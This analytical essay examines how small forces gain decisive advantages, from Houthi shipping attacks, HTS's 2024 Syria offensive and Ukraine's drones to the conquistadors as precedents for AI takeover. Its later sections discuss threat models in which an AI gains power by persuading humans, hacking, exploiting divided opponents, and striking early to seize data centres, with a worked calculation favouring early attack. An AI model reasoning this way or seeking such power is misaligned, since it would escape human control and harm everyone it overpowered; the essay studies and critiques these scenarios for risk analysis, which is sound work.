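The Houthis are a Yemeni movement that captured the capital, Sanaa, in 2014 and now governs most of the country's people. After joining the Gaza war in October 2023, they began attacking merchant ships that they linked to Israel, and later other ships. Up to 2025, they attacked more than 100 ships, sank four, seized two and killed at least nine sailors, according to The National's *Saudi oil loadings drop by 36%* (2026). Oil shipments through the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, fell from 9.3 million barrels a day in 2023 to 4.1 million in 2024. Egypt lost about $6 billion in Suez Canal revenue in 2024.

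The Houthis did this by attacking very few of the ships that passed. Even at 25 ships a day, about a third of the earlier traffic, some 18,000 would have used the strait in two years, so well under 1 per cent came under attack. But the small risk of losing a ship and its crew led many owners to send their vessels around Africa instead. American and British aircraft began bombing the Houthis in January 2024, and the United States bombed them again in spring 2025, but the Houthis kept their missiles and went on attacking ships. Mountainous land serves them as a secure base, as the sea did for the Portuguese when they threatened ports.

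Large-scale attacks stopped in November 2025 after a ceasefire in Gaza. According to gCaptain's *Red Sea Corridor Slips Back Into Crisis as Houthi Threats Resurface* (2026), the shipping company Maersk returned one of its services to the Red Sea in early February 2026 but began reversing the decision less than a month later. Then the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, and Saudi Arabia moved more than 70 per cent of its crude exports to Yanbu, on the Red Sea, which made the Houthis' position much more valuable.

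On 20 July 2026 the Houthis banned ships from using Saudi ports. Long War Journal's *Houthis announce blockade of Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that ships were already changing course, although the Houthis had not yet attacked any to enforce the ban. The Spokesman-Review's *Ships bound for Saudi Arabia turn around* reported that one Chinese-owned car carrier turned around after its operator received an email cancelling its clearance to pass. Five other ships reversed course at about the same time. Rahman's *Bab Al Mandeb ship traffic slumps 56% since Houthis' Saudi embargo* (2026) reported that traffic through the strait fell 56 per cent within a week. The clearances resemble the passes that Portuguese captains once sold in the same waters, but the Houthis had no fleet to enforce them.

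The Houthis have not closed the strait to everyone. In early November an average of 34 commercial ships a day still used it, and Houthi statements said that non-Saudi vessels could pass safely, according to Gulf News' *Bab al-Mandab ship traffic shows signs of recovery* (2026). In mid-November the Houthis extended their position on land, according to The Maritime Executive's *Houthis Recapture Positions Overlooking the Bab el Mandeb* (2026). Mereja's *Shipping lines return to Suez* reports that government forces said they had pulled back to defend Aden. Even so, several large shipping lines were returning to the Suez route by early December.

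The Houthis also rely on a patron, Iran, which Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* describes as a generous supplier of drones to them and other armed groups. According to Long War Journal, Reuters reported that Iran's leaders had told the Houthis to close the strait if the United States struck Iranian power plants. The Houthis gave a different reason, Saudi Arabia's long blockade of Yemen. Both may have mattered. Because Iran arms the Houthis, their record is weak evidence of what a small force could do without a state to arm it.

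### Eleven days in Syria, 2024

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) was an Islamist group that controlled much of Idlib, in north-western Syria. It had once been al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, but according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, it broke away and dealt crippling defeats to both al-Qaeda and the Islamic State in its region. On 27 November 2024, HTS and its allies attacked government positions west of Aleppo. On 8 December they took Damascus, and President Bashar al-Assad fled.

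Most estimates put HTS at 10,000 to 30,000 fighters, while the Syrian army had well over 100,000 men on paper. Under Lanchester's square law, for 30,000 fighters to match 100,000 soldiers in a single battle, each fighter would have to be about eleven times as effective as each soldier. But the army never fought as a single force, and many of its soldiers hardly fought.

Drones helped most in the first week. The Syria analyst Charles Lister counted up to 20 drone strikes a day by an HTS unit called the Falcon Brigade (cited in Dass 2024, *Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's Drone Force*). Its targets included tanks, artillery and troop gatherings, and drone strikes killed at least two senior commanders and reportedly a third. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism, adds that larger drones let HTS hit command centres far behind the front. But HTS had used drones since 2019 without moving the front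 line. Even the October 2023 attack on a military academy in Homs, which killed more than 100 people and which most observers blamed on HTS, did not move it.

HTS had also changed how it commanded its fighters. New Lines Magazine's *Inside the Battle for Aleppo* contrasts the discipline of the 2024 campaign with the disjointed operations of earlier years. From mid-2020 HTS sought agreements with groups it had fought, though some of its members left in protest. Enab Baladi's *Opposition controls.. Assad collapses* notes that in 2024 all statements came from one operations room and named no individual faction. HTS had a military academy and specialised units for artillery, drones and other tasks. Aaron Zelin, who studies jihadist groups, called it "essentially a polished proto-military" in a Financial Times report reproduced in Today in the Markets' *How Syria’s rebels became makers of drones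 and guided missiles*.

The army's collapse then accounted for much of HTS's success. Government positions near Aleppo fell one after another, and retreating soldiers left weapons behind for the rebels, as Middle East Eye reported. The army fought harder around Hama, which fell on 5 December, but put up little resistance at Homs or Damascus. Rebels from southern Syria, who had nothing like HTS's drone force, reached the capital at about the same time as HTS. This suggests that by the last few days, Assad's government would have fallen to almost any organised opponent.

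Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed ground forces had prevented such a collapse before, and had helped Assad retake Aleppo in 2016. In 2024 Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had just badly damaged Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement whose fighters had supported Assad. The Counter Extremism Project's *Rebels Seize Aleppo, Renewing Fighting in Decade-Long Syrian Conflict* reports that Russian and government aircraft still bombed the rebels, but no strong ground force followed up the strikes.

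Assad's lack of ground support probably mattered most, since the rebels had repeatedly lost territory when he had it. The comparison is imperfect because HTS had since become better organised and better armed. Its new command let it take advantage of the opportunity, and its drones probably explain some of the speed of its advance.

HTS went on to rule as well. In January 2026 its government's forces took two Kurdish-majority districts of Aleppo and then much of the north-east from the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces. Janes' *Hayat Tahrir al-Sham’s capture of northeast Syria* (2026) describes the campaign. By then HTS had the resources of a state. Its leaders and most of its fighters were also Syrians, so unlike Cortés and Clive, they could recruit and govern without first finding local allies.

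### How long a drone advantage lasts in Ukraine

Ukraine is too large to count as a small actor, but its war with Russia is the best evidence of how fast rivals catch up with cheap weapons. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine adapted small commercial drones faster than Russia did. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst, says in The Cipher Brief's *What the US Can Learn from Ukraine's Drone Revolution* that many of the most expert Ukrainian drone units have their own workshops. They also draw on civilian volunteers and private companies, which she thinks Russia has found harder to do.

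Russia responded by acquiring its own drone arsenal, which reduced Ukraine's early advantage, according to War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, reported that by February 2024 both sides were jamming radio signals, putting up nets, using drones to attack other drones and hunting drone operators. During 2024 Russia fielded drones that jamming could not stop, and by early 2025 Ukraine was fielding its own.

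These changes took months, whereas Oman took about 150 years to build a navy that could pursue the Portuguese across the Indian Ocean. Few of the advantages in Ukraine lasted long enough to count as an edge as defined here. They still won battles, and a brief advantage might be enough for a small force that needs only one quick victory. A force that has to beat several rivals in turn would need a new advantage for each campaign.

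The scale of production also favours large states. Tsiporah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, estimates daily drone use in the war at 10,000. That is 500 times Lister's upper figure for HTS's daily strikes, although Fried's figure includes drones that carry no explosives. HTS could make a difference with 20 strikes a day because its opponent had few countermeasures and was already close to collapse.

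### Accessible weapons and mature institutions

The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin thinks accessible technology gives small groups much more power than they used to have. Her *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020) distinguishes closed from open periods of innovation. In a closed period, governments pay for expensive weapons and restrict access to them. Nuclear weapons, which can protect even a small state from attack, are the clearest example. In an open period, companies sell useful technology to everyone, and ordinary users combine it in ways its inventors did not expect. Cronin dates the present open period from 1993, when the US government began deliberately opening advanced information technology to commercial development. She compares it with the late nineteenth century, when independent inventors produced the radio, the aeroplane and high explosives.

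There is good evidence that access has widened. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) reports that almost anyone with a credit card can now buy drones, which were once available only to states, and that plots by domestic extremists to use them have increased rapidly. But having such weapons is far from being able to overthrow a state. Revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II with dynamite bombs in 1881, but the Russian monarchy lasted another 36 years. A small group's enemies can also use an open technology, so Cronin's argument better explains why more groups can do serious harm than how any of them could keep an advantage.

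Her historical examples also show how much a technology's value depends on its user. Germany had better radar technology than Britain at the start of the Second World War, but Britain built radar into every part of its air defence and benefited far more from it.

In *Nonstate Warfare*, as summarised by the Council on Foreign Relations, the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that many non-state armies now fight more conventionally than many state armies do. He says that how they fight depends more on their internal politics than on their weapons, specifically on how mature their institutions are and how much they think they have at stake. Hezbollah, one of his examples, has a leadership council and formal offices that let it make and carry out decisions without depending on personalities.

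Syria supports Biddle's view. Other rebel factions also had small drones, but HTS combined them with an academy, specialised units and a single command. Drone attacks elsewhere also fit his view. In *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2026), Dass attributes the adoption of drones to conditions inside a group combined with outside help. War on the Rocks reports that over 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa, although people can buy drones almost anywhere. However, the region has many wars, so institutions may not be the main reason for this concentration. Institutions are also of limited help against a much stronger enemy. In September 2024 Israel killed Hezbollah's leader and many of its senior commanders within a few weeks.

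*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed test of what drones can do by themselves. It describes air warfare as a contest between hiders and finders, in which aircraft try to avoid detection while defenders try to locate and destroy them. If drones had changed this contest, they should have favoured attackers, helped weaker sides against stronger ones and made close combat unnecessary. Calcara and colleagues found none of these effects in Libya, Syria or the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh.

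In Nagorno-Karabakh, the drones belonged to the stronger side. Armenia and Azerbaijan had spent about the same on defence in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion to Armenia's $638 million, and it had Turkish equipment and advisers. Azerbaijan's drones did great damage while Armenia's air defences were weak, but they became less effective after Armenia fielded better Russian systems. The most important battle, for the town of Shusha, took place in fog that kept the drones away. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers marched over mountains for five days to reach the town and then, supported by artillery, fought some 2,000 Armenian soldiers at close range.

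This evidence covers only drones of more than 600 kilograms that fly at medium altitude, so we can infer little from it about the small drones that HTS and both sides in Ukraine have used. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drone Hype and Airpower Amnesia* argues that small drones have changed ground combat far more than air warfare. The US Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* uses Lanchester's laws, among other models, to explain why. An army has to gather its soldiers to take or defend an objective, but a large group is an easy target where cheap drones are everywhere.

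If this is right, small drones reduce the larger army's advantage under the square law, because that army can no longer safely concentrate its numbers. But a small force also has to concentrate its soldiers to capture a city, and it has fewer to lose. Cheap drones should therefore help it more with denial than with conquest, unless the defenders leave before it arrives, as Assad's soldiers did at Damascus.

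## The conquistadors as a precedent for AI, 2014–2024

Writers on AI became interested in these conquests because they wanted to know how large a lead an AI system, or the people controlling it, would need to take over the world. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. He thought a project might gain one if its AI improved too fast for rivals to catch up. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that slower progress could also produce such a lead. Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, called this an argument by analogy with history and at best one argument among many.

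His next post on the subject was about the conquistadors. Many people he respected believed that an AI could take over only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined. In his later review of the post, he called their reasoning "The China Argument". They argued that China is far more capable than any single person yet cannot take over the world, so an AI would have to be enormously more capable than the most powerful human.

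This belief corresponds to the hardest case in the earlier illustration based on Lanchester's laws, in which the small force must beat all its rivals together. Kokotajlo thought real conquests were usually closer to the case in which the small force beats one rival and then recruits from it.

The disagreement affects estimates of AI risk. Kokotajlo cited a report in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines that an AI with goals its makers did not intend has escaped, sought power and done at least a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith gave such an AI only a 40 per cent chance of then taking over the world.

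### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, offered Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque as counterexamples. He warned that he was not a historian and had read only Wikipedia articles on the subject. Each man began with a tiny fraction of the soldiers and wealth of the states he attacked. By Kokotajlo's estimate, Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. All three came from the same small part of Europe within about thirty years, so Kokotajlo doubted that luck or individual genius could explain their success.

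He also thought the conquistadors' technology was better, but not overwhelmingly. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Mexica and the Incas, but armoured men could still die and powder was scarce. Albuquerque's enemies had more cannon than he did in several battles.

Kokotajlo then imagined that Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He doubted that they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spaniards did. He concluded that the Spaniards must have had some advantage besides equipment, and guessed that it was skill in strategy and diplomacy, including knowing whom to ally with and which promises they could safely break. He attributed this skill to experience, since Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent decades taking ports and building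 forts along the African coast.

The conquerors also exploited conflicts among local peoples, even though they fought one another in both Mexico and Peru.

Kokotajlo inferred that an AI would not need swarms of tiny self-copying robots or any other new physical technology to take over. Better software might be enough, for example to fly drones, break into computers, analyse intelligence and persuade people. The war might be between groups of people rather than between humans and machines. One group might take advice from AI systems and defeat groups that did not, and by the end the AI systems might be the real rulers, with obedient humans suppressing everyone else.

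The example of the 500 warriors is weaker than it looks. If the warriors had come from Tlaxcala, their neighbours would already have had reasons to fear them, and no ships would have brought them more men and gunpowder. They might have failed for those reasons even if they had been as cunning as Cortés. Kokotajlo also understated the help the conquerors received when he wrote that they more or less succeeded without support from home. Ships brought Cortés reinforcements before the final siege, and Albuquerque was a royal governor who commanded the crown's fleets.

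### Predictions about the history books

In *Predictions/questions about conquistadors?* (2020), Kokotajlo predicted, with percentages, what he would conclude from further reading, and later scored his predictions against a nineteenth-century history of both conquests. He had been 80 per cent confident he would conclude that Cortés had more than a one-in-ten chance of winning without disease, and he did reach that conclusion. He had ranked steel armour as the most important Spanish technology, followed by horses, but reversed the order after reading the book. He had not listed ships, but decided that the brigantines might have been necessary for victory.

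The evidence for a Spanish advantage in experience is much better for Peru than for Mexico. The book reported that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before sailing and that the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. But the Mexica followed Cortés's movements closely from the time he arrived, and Kokotajlo could not decide whether their diplomacy had been worse than Cortés's.

Publishing predictions in advance was good practice, but Kokotajlo also judged the results himself, and a reader pointed out that his criteria were vague. One of his main reasons for discounting disease was that Cortés had ruled all Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, but this is Cortés's own account, which Townsend and Brooks doubt. The book was by William Prescott, whose influence Dyck treats as something recent historians have had to overcome. Another reader recommended Restall and other modern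 historians, and Kokotajlo later reported that he had read three books by historians and still endorsed his post.

### Conquest as a process

Kokotajlo set out a more general model in a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describing military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. A would-be ruler does this partly by beating rivals in battle and partly by becoming the leader whom people support because they expect others to do the same. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and some rivals join without fighting.

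This is a better argument than the claim about cunning, because it explains how a modest advantage can have a huge effect. It also corrects the impression left by the post's comparison of numbers. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés began the final assault on Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Mexica warriors, so the two sides may have been about equal in numbers by then. The people Kokotajlo was arguing against may therefore have been roughly right about the strength a conqueror needs by the end, though they were wrong about what he needs at the start.

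One commenter on the talk compared conquest to an epidemic. A disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person on average, and otherwise dies out. Above that threshold, its final reach depends more on how many people it can infect than on exactly how contagious it is.

Suppose a force of 1,000 grows by 20 per cent in each campaign because it recruits more people than it loses. After twenty campaigns it has about 38,000. If it instead shrinks by 10 per cent each time, it ends with about 120. An observer who saw only the first campaign might not notice much difference between the two forces.

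But conquerors usually stop before they have conquered everyone. Another participant asked why no empire had ever ruled the world if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo answered that large empires are harder to communicate across and hold together. A third participant added that the largest premodern empires seemed to stop growing at around 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which exceeded this, split within a generation.

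The model fits the East India Company best, because Bengal's taxes paid for the armies that conquered the next territory. It fits the Portuguese less well. They recruited local soldiers too, but each new port needed a garrison and supply ships, and their rivals soon cast copies of their guns. An opponent who learns to resist is like a person who becomes immune, so the growth rate can fall below the threshold even after many victories.

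### The dispute about disease

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, argued that disease was the main cause of the American conquests and that Kokotajlo had missed it. Barnett noted that Europeans did not conquer most African states until the late nineteenth century, although he thought many of those states had no better technology than the Mexica or the Incas. He suggested that if the conquests held a lesson about AI, it was that an AI might create a pandemic.

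Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Albuquerque. He added that even if disease had destroyed 90 per cent of the local peoples' strength, the conquerors would still have faced odds that looked impossible. The claim would then be that a small force can take a region 1,000 times its size instead of 10,000, which he found almost as striking. He also thought the death toll by the time of the conquests was closer to half the population.

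Barnett objected that strength does not fall in proportion to population. A state that loses 90 per cent of its people may lose its chain of command and stop functioning. An epidemic also weakens a society from within, whereas a foreign attack may unite it.

For a time Kokotajlo accepted part of this. He added to his post the qualification that small forces can win "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading the histories. The large armies that Atahualpa and Manco raised in the 1530s show that the Inca state still functioned, which counts against Barnett. But the qualification was worth keeping, because Pizarro probably could not have succeeded without the civil war, which an epidemic may have caused. In the cases where a small force overthrew a large state, the force's opponents were already divided, whether or not by disease.

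### Whether the Spaniards were in charge

Restall and others argue that local leaders used the Spaniards for their own ends, which raises a different problem for the argument from cunning. One example is the massacre in the city of Cholula, where Cortés's men and their Tlaxcalan allies killed many of the local lords on the way to Tenochtitlan. Cortés told the king that he had acted to prevent treachery. According to Not Even Past's account of Restall's work, the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre without the Spaniards, to punish Cholula for leaving their alliance and joining the Mexica.

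If Restall is right, one of Cortés's most ruthless decisions was not really his, which weakens Kokotajlo's claim that the Spaniards won because they were better diplomats. But the danger that worried Kokotajlo remains, since the Tlaxcalans had good reasons for what they did and still ended up under Spanish rule. People who used an AI against their enemies could likewise lose control of the outcome, even if the AI had no special talent for manipulation.

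Kokotajlo argued that the important date is the last one on which the losers could have expelled the invaders, even if full control took generations. That standard is reasonable, but nobody can identify the date precisely. Later epidemics and continued settlement also strengthened the Spaniards' position, for reasons unrelated to how they had won.

### Ships, armour and the size of the edge

Other critics thought Kokotajlo had underestimated the technology. One reader suggested that sailing technology mattered much more to Albuquerque's success than a quick reading implied. The reader pointed out that the monsoons made trade in the Indian Ocean highly predictable, so a few well-armed ships could do great damage by waiting on the usual routes. Kokotajlo accepted that the Portuguese advantage was mainly naval but did not think this was enough to explain the conquests, because Albuquerque also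 fought many battles on land.

Albuquerque's defeats at Calicut and Aden, where his men fought too far from their ships to get effective help from them, support the critic. The Portuguese had a large lead at sea and a small one on land, and calling this a modest lead overall hides why they won. Albuquerque's campaigns are better evidence of what an actor can do with a large advantage in one place that its opponents cannot reach.

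In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, Daniel Filan made a similar point about Mexico, suggesting that armour the enemy's weapons can hardly pierce might count as a "god-like" power even if it looks unremarkable on a list of equipment. Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards had exchanged their metal armour for Mexica cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the Mexica nearly wiped the Spaniards out more than once. Both men had a point, because the Spanish advantage depended heavily on where they fought.

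### Albuquerque in the post and in the record

The post is least accurate about Albuquerque. Kokotajlo describes a Portuguese plan of 1506 to seize strategic ports "so that no one else can trade there", and writes that Albuquerque had completed it by 1513. But Albuquerque failed to take Aden that year and did not secure Hormuz until 1515. Asian merchants also kept trading throughout the Indian Ocean.

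Kokotajlo also includes the Ottomans and Mughals among the powers over which Portugal had a victorious lead. The Mughal Empire did not exist until 1526, eleven years after Albuquerque died. The Ottomans did not conquer Egypt until 1517, and the fleet Portugal defeated at Diu in 1509 belonged to the Mamluks and their allies. Almeida, not Albuquerque, won that battle.

These errors matter because Kokotajlo's first reply to Barnett relies on Albuquerque, the only one of the three who succeeded without the help of disease. With the errors corrected, he is an example of a small force that seized and held ports while the large states around them survived. The East India Company would have been a better choice. Another reader suggested Clive's takeover of Bengal, where a private company gained control of a rich province without the help of an epidemic. But the Company took about sixty years after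 Plassey to become supreme in India, so it does not support Kokotajlo's claim that such conquests can be quick.

### Three successes and the missing failures

Kokotajlo expected readers to accuse him of choosing convenient examples. He answered that the Mexica and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. He had also guessed, after thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, that the same period would contain a similar story. He looked for one and found Albuquerque's on the day he started writing.

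That is some evidence of a pattern, but Kokotajlo was looking for another success. When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve expeditions that had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He did not mention the Spanish defeat in Chile, the European expeditions to North Africa or the East India Company's first war with the Mughals. Adding these three failures would make the record three successes out of six, though those six are not a random sample either.

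The original three cases were not independent, since Pizarro copied Cortés, so we cannot calculate from them how often a small force with a modest edge succeeds, let alone how often an AI would. That would require a full list of comparable attempts and a reason to think that an AI's attempt would resemble them. A single counterexample is enough to refute a rule, so the conquistadors give us good reason to reject the rule that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else combined. But we cannot use them to tell whether Carlsmith's 40 per cent should have been 20 or 80.

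Kokotajlo wrote in the original post that his cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI. He later collected his historical comparisons in *Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future*, where he again described them as precedents and analogies.

### Why competing conquerors might attack early

By 2024, other writers had used Cortés to make a different argument, about timing. Europeans were likely to overpower the Mexica over several decades, whatever Cortés did. He could have waited for a larger force, but then another Spaniard might have got there first. He attacked early and came close to losing everything.

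Several AI systems with different goals might each have to choose between attacking now and waiting. Each would grow stronger relative to humans by waiting, but a rival might meanwhile seize the data centres and other resources they all wanted. Suppose an AI has a 40 per cent chance of winning if it attacks now and a 90 per cent chance if it waits a year and no rival acts first. If there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival will act during that year and shut it out, waiting gives it only a 36 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.9), so it does better by attacking now. Human allies could bring the attack forward by improving the AI's immediate chances.

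Competition therefore makes an early attempt more likely, but also more likely to fail. The argument assumes that the AI systems have conflicting goals, that none of them quickly gets far ahead, and that defeat is no worse for them than being shut out. If humans would destroy an AI whose attack failed, while one that waited could expect a share of whatever its rivals won, waiting might be the better choice.

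### Bargaining instead of fighting

War also destroys things that both sides want. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, partly because doing so would serve many different goals an AI might have. A commenter on Dung's paper replied that AI systems would probably compromise instead, because trade usually takes fewer resources and is safer than war. In standard economic models of war, this is true even when neither side cares about the other.

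Suppose two sides are contesting resources worth 100. The stronger side has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that would cost each side 10. On average, it would gain 60 by fighting and the weaker side would gain 20. A settlement that gives the stronger side anything between 60 and 80 leaves both better off than war.

Another commenter gave two reasons why the two sides might still fight. They may disagree about the odds. If an AI is 99 per cent sure of winning, it will want at least 89 to keep the peace. If the humans think they have an even chance, they will want at least 40, and the two demands add up to more than 100. The humans may also be unable to trust a settlement, because the AI could take everything once it was stronger. Oak and Swamy used similar reasoning to explain why Indian states did not unite against the East India Company.

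The first commenter answered that most countries are at peace most of the time, even though people already misjudge their chances. This is a fair objection to treating war as inevitable, but human states have long experience of one another's armies, while nobody has fought a war against an AI. Economists also still disagree about what causes wars, so their models are not a reliable basis for predicting war or peace.

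Peace might not protect the weaker side. If the stronger side's chance of victory rises from 70 to 95 per cent, the weaker side can expect to lose 5 by fighting, so it would do better to accept nothing than to fight. Awadh, for example, stayed at peace with the Company after 1765 but still lost about half its territory to it.

### Park and Tegmark on divided opponents

Kokotajlo assumed that a small force benefits from its opponents' divisions. Park and Tegmark (2023) built a mathematical model of how this works in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*. They focused mainly on companies replacing human workers, and on how people whose jobs were still safe failed to support those who had already lost theirs, but they intended the model to cover military conflicts too.

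One side, the defenders, has *m* parts, and the side that threatens them has *n*. They fight a series of battles. The defenders lose the war when they have lost *m* more battles than they have won, and they win it when they have won *n* more than they have lost. If the threat is *s* times as strong as all the defenders together, each battle is between an average part of each side, and the defenders win it with probability

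p = 1/(1 + sm/n).

Their chance of winning the war is then

q = [1 − (sm/n)ᵐ] / [1 − (sm/n)ᵐ⁺ⁿ],

or m/(m + n) when the two sides' parts are equally strong. The table applies these formulas to a threat that is not divided, so *n* is 1.

| Strength of the threat compared with all the defenders together | Defenders' chance if united | If in two parts | If in five parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 91% | 97% | 98% |
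| Equal | 50% | 43% | 20% |
| Double | 33% | 24% | 10% |

Defenders facing a weak enemy benefit slightly from dividing into a few parts, because they can lose more battles before they lose the war. Against a strong enemy, each part is too weak to win its battle. Park and Tegmark prove that when the threat is strong enough, the defenders do best by uniting completely.

They then ask whether the defenders will unite. Each member would have to give something up immediately, and any member can veto the union. A member agrees only if the increase in the chance of victory, multiplied by the value it places on winning, is at least as large as the value of what it gives up. In the bottom row, moving from five parts to one raises the chance by about 23 percentage points, so each member should be willing to give up as much as 23 per cent of what victory is worth to it. But a member who wrongly believes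 that the threat is only one-tenth as strong as the defenders will think unity makes things worse, and will refuse however little it would have to give up.

Members also refuse if they care little about the future, think defeat would do them little harm, expect to gain from the enemy's victory, or believe the war is already lost. Mir Jafar, for example, expected to gain from the Company's victory at Plassey. An enemy can therefore benefit by encouraging any of these attitudes among its opponents.

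Park and Tegmark support the model with three military examples, including Napoleon's campaign in Italy in 1796–97, when his 38,000 men defeated 52,000 Austrians and Piedmontese by separating them. But Park and Tegmark chose cases in which division was disastrous, whereas the Mapuche were probably harder to conquer because they were divided.

The model also keeps the strength of each part fixed throughout the war, so it leaves out the recruits and taxes that made Cortés and the East India Company stronger after each success. It therefore probably understates how much a conqueror can gain from fighting its opponents one at a time.

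## Whether a small group could gain and keep a lead in AI, 2025–2026

Kokotajlo's argument starts with a small actor that already has an edge. Portuguese naval guns gave an edge for decades, while drones in Ukraine have rarely given one for more than a few months. Whether AI could give a small actor an edge depends partly on who the actor is. A frontier laboratory, or the few people who run it, builds frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. A small state might try to build its own models or host somebody else's. A group with little money would have to use other people's models.

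### How long a model stays on top

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus, from another American company, Anthropic, overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead up to June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

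A company can lead for longer than any one of its models, because it can replace them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI took first place in September 2024 with o1-mini and kept it with o1 until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. OpenAI retook first place about three weeks later with o3 and, judging by the dates and scores in Epoch's tables, kept it until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. If so, OpenAI led for all but two or three weeks of those fourteen months.

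But o1 was not far ahead. In February 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within one point of it. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point is less than a month of progress. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when the margins of error overlap, so seven weeks somewhat understates how long a model keeps a clear lead.

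In another measure, people choose between two models' answers, and their votes determine ratings like those in chess. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic ranked first, 22 points ahead of OpenAI in fourth. Under the standard chess formula, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53 per cent of the time.

### How quickly open-weight models follow

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months, or eight index points, since January. Eight points is nearly seven months of progress at the average rate, so the gap may have been wider than four months.

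In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyber skills of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

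Later evidence suggests that open-weight models may not keep gaining. Some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen came in April 2026, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and neither Chinese model had matched them. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to the technology news site The Decoder. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so comparing their results does not show that the gap has widened since July.

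A few months' delay matters less to a group that only wants to do damage. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. People who download a model can also remove its safeguards.

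But such a group's enemies can download the same model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes. To gain an edge from an open-weight model, a group would therefore have to use it much better than its rivals did, as HTS did with small drones in Syria.

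### Chips, power and money

Computing power is harder to copy than a published model. Epoch AI found that every model to top its index since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. If China has not caught up, a small state is unlikely to take the lead with its own models.

A small state with spare electricity might instead host data centres for a foreign company. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*), so a willing host would have some leverage. It could threaten to cut off the electricity, but the company would still control the model and could run it elsewhere.

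Frontier laboratories must keep buying chips to stay ahead. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold each year, so a laboratory that stopped buying chips would lose about 70 per cent of its share in twelve months. Outside investors pay for much of this spending. A laboratory therefore depends on outsiders, much as Rhodes's company in southern Africa, which had few people of its own, depended on British industry for its guns.

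Greater computing power has sometimes given only a short lead. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 120 times as much computing power to train as DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that came out five months later and scored almost the same. Epoch calls its Grok 4 figure speculative, but the difference would be large even if that figure were several times too high.

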